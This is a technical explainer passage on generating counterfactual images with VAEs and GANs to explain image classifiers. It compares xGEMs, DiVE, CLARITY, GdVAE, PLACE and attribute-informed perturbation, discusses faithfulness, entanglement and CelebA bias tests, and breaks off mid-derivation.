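# Counterfactual images from GANs and VAEs for explaining image classifiers

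## What a counterfactual image is and what it should show

A counterfactual image is a synthetic picture, usually an altered copy of a real photograph, that shows what would have to differ for an image classifier to give another answer. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label to a picture, such as "smiling" for a face. It gives no reason for the label, and its weights are too numerous and interdependent for a person to work out the reason from them. Counterfactual images apply to pictures a kind of explanation that has also been proposed for automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling the person affected what change in their data would have led to a different outcome. *Generative Counterfactuals for Neural Networks via Attribute-Informed Perturbation* (Yang, Liu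 and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that the loan would have been approved if their monthly income had been $7,000 instead of $5,000.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to label celebrity portraits as smiling or not. Its labels matched the human labels on 91% of test pictures. When the network gave a portrait a smile probability below 0.5, they searched for an altered version that would score 0.75. In one of their pairs, the original face is unsmiling and the altered face smiles, though the change is slight enough to need a close look. The network is the target classifier, and its weights stay fixed during the search. The unsmiling portrait is the query image, and the altered portrait is the counterfactual image.

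A second network drew the altered face, and it had learned from photographs which features tend to go together. The change suggests that the target classifier responds to smiles. But if the new face had also worn lipstick, we could not tell from the picture alone whether the classifier treats lipstick as evidence of a smile or whether the second network had merely learned to draw the two together.

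### The formal problem

Let $f$ be a target classifier that outputs 0 for the undesired answer and 1 for the desired one, and let $x_0$ be a query image with $f(x_0)=0$. Yang and colleagues define the counterfactual image $x^*$ as

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x:\;P(x)>\eta}\; l(x,x_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)=1 .$$

The condition $f(x)=1$ means that the classifier gives the desired answer. Minimizing the distance $l$ selects the image closest to the query that meets this condition. Without $l$, any smiling face of any person would qualify, and it could differ from the query in many irrelevant ways. $P(x)$ is the probability density of real images of the relevant kind, here portraits, and the threshold $\eta$ excludes images that are too unlike them.

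The distance term helps keep unnecessary changes out of a counterfactual. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) compares two alternatives to a rejected loan application, both of which would be approved. The only difference is that the more distant one also changes the applicant from a woman to a man. This change is not necessary for approval, but a developer who saw only the more distant alternative might suspect a gender bias that the model does not have.

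Dropping the density condition leaves the recipe for an adversarial example, an image altered imperceptibly so that the classifier errs:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x_0+\delta)\neq f(x_0).$$

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels holds roughly 200,000 numbers. A search that can change each one separately can find a combination that changes the classifier's answer but leaves the mouth unchanged. Wachter and colleagues had already noted that, under the right distance function, the closest possible world and the smallest adversarial perturbation are the same. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) calls searching for counterfactuals and searching for adversarial perturbations formally equivalent, which leaves open why only the counterfactuals seem to explain anything.

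Papers differ on what separates a counterfactual from an adversarial example. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024), the two definitions are identical except that the density $P(x)$ must be above a threshold for a counterfactual and below it for an adversarial example. Yang and colleagues add that a person must be able to see the change in a counterfactual. Freiesleben gives more weight to misclassification: an adversarial example must fool the classifier, whereas a face altered to have a real smile is correctly labeled "smiling". All three approaches leave a practical difficulty, since nobody can write down $P(x)$ for portraits, and generative networks supply a substitute.

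### How a generator keeps the search among realistic images

A variational autoencoder (VAE), the design that Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), joins two networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution $q(z|x)$ over short numerical codes $z$. Training draws a code $z=\mu+\sigma\odot\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and the decoder turns that code back into an image. Both networks adjust their weights to maximise

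$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big]-D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. Subtracting it pulls the codes of all training images into one region, the latent space, where small steps tend to change the image gradually.

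The basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set a generator $G$, which turns a random code into an image, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Training alternates between updating $D$ on a batch of real and generated images, so that it separates them better, and updating $G$ on a fresh batch of codes, so that $D$ makes more mistakes. "Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. This guarantee does not extend to actual networks, and a generator can collapse, mapping many codes to the same image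 and losing much of the variety in the data. A GAN also has no explicit density, so it can't be used to check directly whether a given image satisfies $P(x)>\eta$.

A conditional GAN lets the user control what it generates. In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, Mirza and Osindero (2014) gave both the generator and the discriminator an extra input $y$, such as a class label. They demonstrated the method on handwritten digits, where the discriminator can reject a well-drawn 3 labeled 7. In work on counterfactuals, $y$ can be the output that the target classifier should give.

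With a decoder or generator $G$ in hand, the search can run over codes instead of pixels. In their survey *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues give the common form,

$$z^{*}=\arg\min_z\;\ell\big(f(G(z)),y^{*}\big)+\lambda\,c\big(x_0,G(z)\big),$$

where $\ell$ penalises any answer other than the desired $y^*$, $c$ penalises departure from the query, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The space is far smaller: for digit images of 784 pixels, Goldwasser and Hooker used a VAE with 64 latent coordinates. Every candidate also passes through $G$, which filters out most pixel noise. The filter leaks, however. Kirilenko and colleagues warn that the optimisation can push $z$ outside the region the prior covers, and there the decoder has had little training.

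### Realism is not faithfulness

A counterfactual image is valid if the target classifier gives it the desired label. Validity is the easiest property to check because it only requires running the classifier on the image. The flip rate is the share of images that are valid. How close a counterfactual is to the query image depends on the chosen distance measure. Pixel distance can be misleading because a change of lighting alters every pixel, but a human viewer sees it as one change.

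For realism the usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Real and generated images both go through Inception-v3, a network pretrained on general photographs, and the activations of its last pooling layer serve as a description of each image. With means $m_w, m$ and covariances $C_w, C$ of these descriptions for the real and the generated set,

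$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is better. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images per measurement and showed that the distance rises steadily as they add noise, blur or black rectangles to real pictures. Their sample sheets of generated faces range from an FID of 500 down to 3. The formula doesn't involve the target classifier or pair a counterfactual image with its query, so a method that returned the query images unaltered would score almost perfectly while explaining nothing.

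A counterfactual image is faithful to the degree that the features it changes are the ones the target classifier relies on. Validity and realism do not guarantee faithfulness, even together. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises the concern that generative models can produce plausible counterfactuals that do not match the classifier's actual decision logic. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier's output can vary erratically with small changes, even among realistic images. A search for the smallest realistic change can exploit this variation and produce an adversarial example that looks like a photograph. Keeping the counterfactual close to the original can also make the explanation less useful. For a face already near the border between "smiling" and "serious", the smallest change that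 flips the label may be a faint mixture of unrelated changes, though a plain change to the mouth would tell the viewer more. Bender and colleagues prefer a lower-quality image that clearly shows the features in use to a better-looking one that does not, which seems right for the purpose of explanation.

### Extra change and missing change

Much of the evidence comes from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 pictures of 10,000 celebrities that Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) presented in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. A labelling company marked each picture for forty attributes, including smiling, blond hair and eyeglasses. These labels make it easy to train classifiers and to track what an edit changes. But some of them are highly correlated, such as "Attractive" and "Heavy Makeup", and both generators and classifiers trained on CelebA can learn these correlations.

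A counterfactual image can be unfaithful because it includes an extra change, meaning a change to a feature that the classifier ignores. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe a classifier trained on CelebA's "Blond Hair" label, which is correlated with "Female" and "Heavy Makeup" in the data. Explanation methods that move the code in a single direction can change hair colour and apparent gender together, which is called entanglement. The change of gender is extra if the classifier uses only hair. But the same image is faithful if the classifier has learned to use gender as a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being part of its meaning. Changing the features separately can show which is the case. In an example from the 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, either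 adding a beard or darkening the hair turns "blond" into "non-blond", so the classifier in that example responds to the beard as well as to hair colour.

The opposite failure is a missing change, where the classifier relies on a feature that the counterfactual image never shows, often because the generator cannot draw it. The 2026 paper by Bender and colleagues examines a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars and finds that it relies partly on graffiti and on the view down a receding track. A generator that never learned to draw graffiti could still produce a valid and realistic counterfactual by reshaping the body of the wagon, and a viewer would not learn that graffiti mattered. In a milder case, Goldwasser and Hooker's generator altered the profile, eyes or hair when reproducing some CelebA portraits, even before any edit.

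A linear model shows how both failures arise. Let the attributes of a generated image be $a=Mz+b$, with $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian, so that $\Sigma=MM^{\top}$ is the covariance of the attributes across generated images. Let the classifier's score be $w^{\top}a$. The gradient of the score with respect to the code is $M^{\top}w$, and a small step of size $s$ along it changes the attributes by

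$$\Delta a=s\,MM^{\top}w=s\,\Sigma w .$$

The weights $w$ describe what the classifier relies on, $\Sigma$ describes what the generator learned from its data, and the picture shows only their product. Suppose the classifier relies on smiles and gives lipstick zero weight, while in the generated images both attributes have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A step that raises the smile by two units then raises lipstick by one, which is an extra change. If graffiti never varies in the generated images, its row in $\Sigma$ is zero, and the step leaves it unchanged however large its weight in $w$. Deep networks are not linear, but the result of a search through their latent spaces also depends on both the classifier and what the generator learned.

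### Questions about the classifier and questions about the world

A counterfactual image should show what would make the classifier label a woman "old", which may differ from how she would look at seventy. An accurate picture of her at seventy would have to change everything that age alters, including her skin, posture and hair. If the classifier uses only hair colour, a faithful counterfactual image changes her hair colour without adding wrinkles, even though it poorly predicts her actual appearance at that age.

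The word "counterfactual" can be confusing here because it has a stricter meaning in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Yang and colleagues place counterfactual explanation on the top rung of Pearl's ladder of seeing, doing and imagining. In Pearl's theory, imagining how things would have gone requires a model of what causes what, but an ordinary VAE or GAN has learned only which features occur together. Kirilenko and colleagues accordingly separate causal generative modelling from the non-causal methods they survey.

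Since these methods appeared, the field has largely moved on to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Diffusion models produce better pictures, but entanglement remains a problem, and the blond-hair edits that also change gender come from diffusion-based methods. Methods that use GANs and VAEs produce counterfactual images in three main ways. xGEMs, DiVE and attribute-informed perturbation search the latent space of a trained generator for a code whose image gets the desired classification. Progressive exaggeration and StylEx use the target classifier's output to train the generator. Counterfactual generative networks compose each image from separately controlled factors, such as an object's shape, its texture and the background, so that one factor can change while the others stay the same.

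## xGEMs and DiVE: searching the latent space of a VAE

### How the search works

In xGEMs and DiVE, the VAE learns from images alone, without the classifier, and its weights stay fixed during the search. *xGEMs* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2018), short for "manifold guided exemplars", proposed such a search. The manifold is the small, curved region that real images occupy among all possible arrangements of pixels, and the VAE's decoder approximates it.

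The objective has the common form of latent search: a distance $L$ from the query plus, in this version, $\lambda$ times the classifier's loss $\ell$. The search starts at the query's own code, $z=E(x_0)$, where $E$ is the encoder. At each step the decoder draws $G(z)$, the classifier scores the drawing, and the chain rule carries the gradient back through the classifier and the decoder to the code, which moves a small step of size $\eta$:

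$$z\leftarrow z-\eta\,\nabla_z\Big[L\big(x_0,G(z)\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(G(z)),y^{*}\big)\Big].$$

The search ends when the label switches, and the image at that point is the counterfactual.

Joshi and colleagues illustrated how xGEMs differ from adversarial examples using points on a parabola, which a straight decision boundary splits into two classes. An adversarial search can leave the parabola to cross the boundary, but the latent search can only move along the curve, so it crosses where real data could lie.

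The intermediate images can also be informative. In a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the search turned a 5 into a 7. Some of the images in between look like a 7 to a person, but the classifier labelled them 8.

*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) uses the same loop but replaces the classification loss with the entropy of the classifier's output, so the search finds a similar image about which the classifier is less uncertain. To get several such images, it starts from several codes and keeps each one within a fixed distance of the query's code. All these searches need the classifier's gradients, but *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) uses an evolutionary search that needs only the classifier's outputs.

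### Testing whether a classifier is confounded

Joshi and colleagues call a classifier confounded by an attribute if that attribute substantially influences its predictions. To test a hair-colour classifier for confounding by gender, they make a counterfactual $\tilde x_i$ for each of $N$ faces and let a separate gender classifier $g$ judge the result. With $a_i$ the gender of the original face, the hair-colour classifier is confounded if

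$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[g(\tilde x_i)\neq a_i\big]>\delta$$

for a chosen threshold $\delta$. The gender classifier must be accurate, and its error rates must be equal for both hair colours. Otherwise its own mistakes could pass for confounding.

Two networks were trained on CelebA to tell black hair from blond. One was trained on all faces with either hair colour, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women, so gender perfectly predicted hair colour in its training data. The table gives the share of counterfactuals in which the apparent gender changed.

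| Query images | Trained on all faces | Trained on black-haired men and blond women |
|---|---|---|
| Black-haired men | 45.5% | 77.2% |
| Black-haired women | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Blond men | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Blond women | 4.8% | 50.2% |
| All | 17.0% | 43.2% |

The search was of the same kind for both classifiers and used a decoder that had no part in their training, so the rise from 17.0% to 43.2% is good evidence that they differ. The 45.5% in the first column is harder to interpret. Blond hair is correlated with being female in CelebA, so the first classifier may use gender, or the decoder may have seen too few blond men to generate one. The metric can't separate these causes, so it is better suited to comparing classifiers than to judging one alone. It also covers only attributes that somebody thought to test. For the second classifier, the search changed the background more than the hair,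 which a test for gender does not detect.

### Why the search stalls

In *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, the same group (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019) applied latent search to decisions about people. They looked for the smallest set of changes that would improve a person's outcome. Later papers call this version REVISE and use it as the standard example of latent search.

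In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) ran REVISE on MNIST until the classifier gave the target digit a probability of 0.99. Some of the results were still ambiguous, and one image meant to be a 1 didn't look like any digit. To find out why, they moved in a straight line between the latent codes of two real digits and plotted the classifier's output along the way. The probability of the second digit stayed close to 0, jumped, and then stayed close to 1.

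They trace the jump to both the classifier and the VAE. Almost no training images fall between one digit and another, so the classifier can put its boundary anywhere in the gap, and the usual training loss favors a steep transition. The VAE gives most of its latent space to the kinds of image that were common in training and only a thin layer to the gap, which makes the transition even steeper when measured in latent steps.

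A short calculation shows what this does to the search. For a two-class classifier, write the probability of the target class as $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the raw score. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_z(-\log p)=-(1-p)\,\nabla_z s .$$

At $p=0.99$, only a hundredth of the score's gradient is left. The search therefore crosses the thin layer and stops on the far side, where the image may be a half-formed digit. The probability can also rise and fall along the path, which creates local optima. In one attempt to turn a 3 into an 8, the search took more than 200 steps to leave a local optimum and then returned an unrealistic image. Averaging the outputs of 50 classifiers helped little, because all their transitions fall in the same thin layer.

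Joshi and colleagues had already found that these curves get steeper as a classifier trains, so a well-trained classifier may be harder to explain with this method than a poorly trained one.

### Why the images blur

VAE images lack fine detail for a different reason. The Kullback–Leibler term in the training objective limits how much information a code can hold, so many slightly different images share nearly the same code. If training measures reconstruction by squared pixel error, the best single output for a code is the average of those images:

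$$\hat x(z)=\arg\min_{\hat x}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-\hat x\|^2\,\big|\,z\big]=\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,z].$$

Suppose a pixel shows dark hair in half of the images and a light background in the rest. The decoder outputs grey, the average of the two. *AVAE* (2020) attributes this blur to the combination of a narrow code and squared error, and *A survey on Variational Autoencoders from a GreenAI perspective* (2021) also considers averaging the likely cause.

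*Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) separates blur in reconstructed training images from blur in newly generated ones, and finds that a model tends to do well at either reconstruction or generation, but not both. When a VAE is used to find counterfactuals, poor reconstruction alters the query image before the search begins, while poor generation sets in as the search moves away from the codes of real images. In either case, if the classifier relies on fine wrinkles or skin texture, the counterfactual will be missing a change because it cannot show these details.

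Better training losses reduce the blur. Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023) penalise blur directly in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, and their loss outperformed several other reconstruction losses on three data sets. DiVE instead uses a loss that compares images by the internal features of a pretrained network, not by pixels.

### Three ways around the stall

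Theobald and colleagues propose to train the classifiers on latent codes in the first place. Their method, CLARITY, minimises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\ell\big(f_m(z),y^{*}\big)+\lambda\,d(z,z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the query's code and $f_1,\dots,f_M$ are classifiers that take a code as input. The latent space has few dimensions and no large empty gaps, so these classifiers change their answers gradually. Averaging also works better here, since the classifiers disagree over a wide region and their mean gives a steadier gradient.

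In the version of their paper presented in 2024, Theobald and colleagues show six conversions of one digit into another. CLARITY produced clean digits, while REVISE, even with an ensemble, produced an unrealistic 0 and failed to turn a 3 into an 8. CLARITY was also about ten times faster because each step skips the decoder. Its accuracy on MNIST was 98%, compared with 99% for a classifier of pixels. When changing hair colour on CelebA, REVISE changed the person's gender or added makeup more often than CLARITY did.

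But CLARITY explains only classifiers that it has trained itself, and the 2022 paper says it is not a tool for debugging an external classifier. This also weakens the comparison on faces, because the two methods explain different classifiers, and the one REVISE explains may actually have used makeup and gender.

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, remove the search altogether. They train a VAE together with a classifier that represents each class as a Gaussian cloud of codes around a mean, the class prototype. If both clouds have the same covariance, the classifier's score is linear, $s(z)=w^{\top}z+b$. The nearest code with a requested score $\delta$ then lies straight along $w$, and putting $z+\kappa w$ into the condition $s=\delta$ gives the length of the step:

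$$z^{\delta}=z+\frac{\delta-w^{\top}z-b}{w^{\top}w}\,w .$$

A user who wants a smile probability of 0.75 sets $\delta=\log(0.75/0.25)\approx1.1$ and gets the code in one calculation. The result is exact only in latent space, because the code may shift when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. An extra training loss penalises this shift. When Haselhoff and colleagues requested probabilities from 0.05 to 0.95, the correlation between requested and obtained values was 0.95 on MNIST and about 0.8 for smiles on CelebA.

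They also tried moving each code towards the prototype of the opposite class. These images were blurrier and further from the query, but they showed that the classifier's "smiling" prototype looks female, which the smaller changes in the nearest-code counterfactuals had not shown. The classifier was in fact slightly less accurate on men, at 89.9% against 91.1%.

Unlike CLARITY and GdVAE, the third method works with a separate image classifier. Lenkiewicz, Musiałek and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Latent Space with Normalizing Flows*, introduce PLACE, which adds an explicit density to the search. A normalizing flow is an invertible network $F$ that maps complicated data to a simple distribution $p_0$, and the change-of-variables rule then gives an exact density for any code:

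$$\log p_F(z)=\log p_0(F(z))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right| .$$

PLACE uses a flow with a separate density for each class. Its objective rewards codes that are probable for the target class and penalises distance from the query, both in latent space and in perceptual features. The classifier term drops to zero once the target probability passes a small margin above 0.5, so the search doesn't have to keep raising the probability where the classifier's output flattens out.

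PLACE, CLARITY and REVISE all flipped every label on CelebA. REVISE's images had by far the worst FID, at 443, against 124 for PLACE and 105 for CLARITY. Yet REVISE's codes had the highest average log density under the flow, at −1,909, compared with −1,951 for PLACE and −2,210 for CLARITY. A code can evidently have a high density under the flow and still decode to a poor image. PLACE's codes had the highest density on MNIST, but there the same flow had guided the search and then scored the results.

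The density term also makes the explanation less faithful to the classifier, because it pulls the code towards features typical of smiling faces, whether or not the classifier responds to them.

### DiVE: looking past the obvious answer

All the methods so far return the nearest or easiest change. For a smile classifier, this usually means adding or removing a smile, which Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) call trivial in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*. A developer already expects the classifier to respond to smiles and would learn more from an image in which a change of hair colour flips the label while the mouth stays the same. The trivial change still confirms that the classifier responds to the right feature, but it can't rule out that the classifier responds to other features as well.

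Their method, DiVE, starts with a VAE of 128 latent coordinates that aims at disentanglement, so that each coordinate controls one attribute. This type of VAE, the β-TCVAE, puts extra weight on one component of the usual Kullback–Leibler term, the total correlation

$$D_{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big),$$

where $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. It is zero when the coordinates are statistically independent. DiVE then looks for $n$ changes $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n$ to the query's code $z$ at the same time and minimises

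$$\sum_i \ell\big(f(G(z+\epsilon_i)),y^{*}\big)+\lambda\sum_i\Big(\|x_0-G(z+\epsilon_i)\|_1+\gamma\|\epsilon_i\|_1\Big)+\alpha\sqrt{\sum_{i\neq j}\cos^2(\epsilon_i,\epsilon_j)} .$$

The penalty on $\|\epsilon_i\|_1$ favours changes to few coordinates. The cosine term favours changes in different directions, but it does not prevent trivial answers, because several coordinates may each control part of a smile.

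DiVE therefore measures how much each coordinate influences the classifier and restricts which ones may change. The measure is the Fisher information matrix. With $p(z)=f(G(z))$ the probability of the label, averaging over the two possible labels gives

$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla_z p\,\nabla_z p^{\top}}{p(1-p)}\right].$$

The classifier is sensitive to coordinates with large diagonal entries. One variant, DiVE-Fisher, sorts the coordinates by these entries, divides them into groups and holds a different group fixed for each counterfactual. When the most influential group is fixed, the search has to flip the label by changing other coordinates. A second variant, DiVE-FisherSpectral, also uses the off-diagonal entries to cluster coordinates that act together. Each counterfactual changes only the coordinates in its own cluster, so no two counterfactuals change the same ones.

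### What DiVE found

Rodríguez and colleagues count a counterfactual as non-trivial if it changes the classifier's prediction but not that of the oracle, a second network used to check whether the true attribute has changed. The oracle builds on a face-recognition network trained on far more images. The following results are for a classifier of CelebA's "Young" attribute. xGEM+ is the xGEMs search with DiVE's network architecture, and xGEM++ also uses the disentangled VAE.

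| Method | Attributes changed per image | Non-trivial |
|---|---|---|
| xGEM+ | 6.92 | 18.6% |
| xGEM++ | 6.70 | 34.6% |
| DiVE | 4.81 | 43.5% |
| DiVE-Fisher | 4.82 | 43.0% |
| DiVE-FisherSpectral | 4.58 | 51.1% |

The disentangled VAE gives the largest gain, 16 points. Sorting the coordinates by Fisher information adds nothing here, and clustering them adds about 8 points.

The advantage over xGEM+ was much smaller when people judged the images. Twenty people looked at counterfactuals for a range of CelebA attributes and decided whether the relevant attribute was present. Based on their answers, 38.4% of xGEM+'s images were non-trivial, compared with 38.7% for DiVE and 41.9% for DiVE-FisherSpectral. The correlation between their answers and the oracle's was only 0.17 to 0.37, depending on the method. The two experiments used different images, so the percentages are not directly comparable,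 but the oracle's errors probably explain part of the large gap in the table.

The definition of a non-trivial counterfactual is also a problem, because it requires an image that the classifier gets wrong, which is close to Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example. The two differ in whether a person can see a meaningful change, such as different hair, and the success rate does not measure that.

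A second experiment used a smile classifier trained on data in which the men smile and the women do not. When DiVE searched for "smiling", 22% of its counterfactuals changed gender, and when it searched for "not smiling", 36% did. For an unbiased classifier, the figures were 10% and 7%. Rodríguez and colleagues compare these percentages with the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, which was 0.75 and 0.67 for the biased classifier. DiVE detects the bias but seems to understate it, though the comparison is loose because an accuracy gap and a share of changed images measure different things.

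DiVE's images were clearly better than xGEM+'s, with an FID of 29.4 against 66.9 for smile counterfactuals. Replacing the perceptual reconstruction loss with a pixel-based one worsened DiVE's FID to 55.9, so reducing blur accounted for much of the improvement.

The last experiment tested whether the VAE needs the classifier's training data. Rodríguez and colleagues trained the VAE on 32 characters of the Latin alphabet, then used it to explain a classifier trained on 16 others, each paired with its own set of fonts. DiVE still found counterfactuals that exposed the classifier's reliance on fonts. The decoder was not trained on those 16 characters, but it could recombine the strokes and font styles it had learned from the other 32.

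### What the classifier controls and what the decoder controls

The linear model's split between classifier and generator carries over to deep networks. In all these searches on image classifiers, the gradient that moves the code is a product of two parts:

$$\nabla_z\,\ell=J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x\,\ell .$$

The vector $\nabla_x\ell$ comes from the classifier and gives the pixel changes that would change its output. The matrix $J_G$ comes from the decoder and gives the pixel changes that a small step in latent space can produce. Multiplying the two removes any pattern that the decoder can't produce, as happened with graffiti in the linear model.

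The method shows that the classifier gives different answers to two particular images. The counterfactual is best compared with the decoder's reconstruction of the query, because the original photograph also differs from it in everything the VAE failed to reproduce. If the reconstruction keeps the original label, then something among the visible differences changed the answer, though any particular difference may have had no effect. DiVE can narrow down the cause by holding some latent coordinates fixed. If the label flips while the coordinates for the mouth are fixed and the mouth looks the same, then the classifier responds to something besides the mouth. A failure to flip the label shows much less, because the decoder may be unable to draw the feature that matters.

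Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object to relying on a separate generative model to learn what realistic data look like, because a counterfactual can then seem plausible even if the classifier hasn't learned this itself. Their method derives plausibility from the classifier, so the counterfactuals are only as plausible as the classifier allows. An implausible counterfactual therefore points to a weakness in the classifier that a good decoder would have hidden.

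## Attribute-informed perturbation: searching with labelled attributes

Attribute-informed perturbation (AIP), a method by Yang and colleagues, changes a latent code $z$ and an attribute vector $a$ together. Each entry of $a$ stands for a named property, such as eyeglasses or blond hair, so a person can see from $a$ which of these properties the search changed. The coordinates of a VAE's latent space have no such names. If DiVE flips a label by moving two of its 128 coordinates, a person has to look at the picture and decide whether they stand for hair, age or lighting.

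The attribute names come from human labels, and the decoder has to learn from those labels what each attribute looks like. Using labelled attributes makes the result easier to read than a list of unnamed coordinates, and also gives the decoder more influence over what the counterfactual image shows.

### The face editor inside the method

For faces, AIP relies on an existing photo editor from *AttGAN* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2017), designed to change chosen attributes of a face and leave everything else alone. It handles thirteen of CelebA's forty attributes: bald, bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, bushy eyebrows, eyeglasses, gender, open mouth, moustache, no beard, pale skin and age. Each attribute is either 1 or 0 during training.

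The encoder $E$ turns a photograph $x$ into a code $z$, and the decoder $G$ draws an image from $z$ and an attribute vector. Given the photograph's own attributes $a$, the decoder should reproduce the photograph. Given a different vector $b$, it should draw the same person with the new attributes, $\hat x=G(E(x),b)$. CelebA has no second photograph of the same person in the same pose with only the moustache added, so training cannot compare $\hat x$ with a correct answer. It uses three indirect losses instead:

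$$L_{rec}=\mathbb{E}\,\|x-G(E(x),a)\|_1,$$

$$L_{att}=-\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{13}\big[b_i\log C_i(\hat x)+(1-b_i)\log(1-C_i(\hat x))\big],$$

$$L_{adv}=-\mathbb{E}\,D(\hat x).$$

The attribute classifier $C$ is trained on real CelebA faces and their labels, and $L_{att}$ is small when $C$ detects the requested attributes in the edited face. The discriminator $D$ scores real photographs higher than generated ones. The encoder and decoder minimise $100L_{rec}+10L_{att}+L_{adv}$.

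He and colleagues removed the losses one at a time. Without the reconstruction loss, the edited faces had the right attributes but looked like other people. Without the attribute loss, the decoder returned the original face regardless of $b$. Without the adversarial loss, it returned roughly the original face with some added noise, enough to make $C$ classify the image as having the requested attributes. He and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack. Yang and colleagues' formula for training the generator includes only a reconstruction loss and a "discrimination loss", which makes the decoder draw the requested attributes. It omits AttGAN's adversarial loss, which is essential because a generator trained on the other two losses alone could learn to add noise that fools $C$ instead of changing the face.

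AttGAN separates correlated attributes better than some earlier editors. In one comparison, an earlier editor that added an average "blond" direction to the code turned all three men into women when used to make their hair blond, while AttGAN kept them male. The separation is still imperfect. When He et al. measured how often editing one attribute disturbed the others, AttGAN did slightly worse than StarGAN, a rival editor from the same month.

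AttGAN's code is also much larger than the codes in the previous section. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, the encoder halves the width and height five times and ends with 1,024 channels, so $z$ holds $4\times4\times1024=16{,}384$ numbers. He and colleagues deliberately left the code unconstrained, with no Kullback–Leibler term pulling it towards a prior, because constraints had made earlier editing methods lose facial detail. This is harmless for attribute editing, since $z$ always comes from a real photograph and only the attributes change. AIP also changes $z$, so the decoder can receive codes that the encoder did not produce, and it was not trained on such codes.

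### The search, step by step

Let $z_0$ be the query's code and $a_0$ its attributes. AIP looks for a code and an attribute vector that minimise

$$L(z,a)=\ell\big(f(G(z,a)),y^{*}\big)+\alpha\big(\|z-z_0\|+\|a-a_0\|\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy between the target classifier's output and the desired label $y^*$. The second term penalises the distance moved in the code and in the attributes. Two update rules run side by side, each with its own step size:

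$$z^{(t+1)}=z^{(t)}-\mu_t\,\nabla_z L,\qquad a^{(t+1)}=a^{(t)}-\nu_t\,\nabla_a L .$$

For images, Yang and colleagues set $\alpha=1.5$. The two step sizes start at 2 and 3, both shrink by a factor of 0.9 after every iteration, and the search may take up to 500 iterations. Their Algorithm 1 then runs as follows:

1. Encode the query image to get $z_0$, and take $a_0$ from its labels.
2. Decode the current $z$ and $a$ into an image, and run the target classifier on it.
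3. If the classifier gives the desired label, return the image.
4. Otherwise compute the gradients of $L$, update $z$ and $a$, multiply both step sizes by 0.9 and go back to step 2, until the iteration limit.

The printed algorithm instead continues the loop while the label is still wrong *or* the count is below the limit, but Yang and colleagues almost certainly meant "and". As printed, the search would run all 500 iterations even after the label had flipped, and it would never end for a query whose label did not flip.

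The limit of 500 hardly matters, because the steps become tiny long before. After $t$ iterations each step size is $0.9^t$ times its first value, and

$$0.9^{43}\approx0.0108,\qquad 0.9^{44}\approx0.0097,$$

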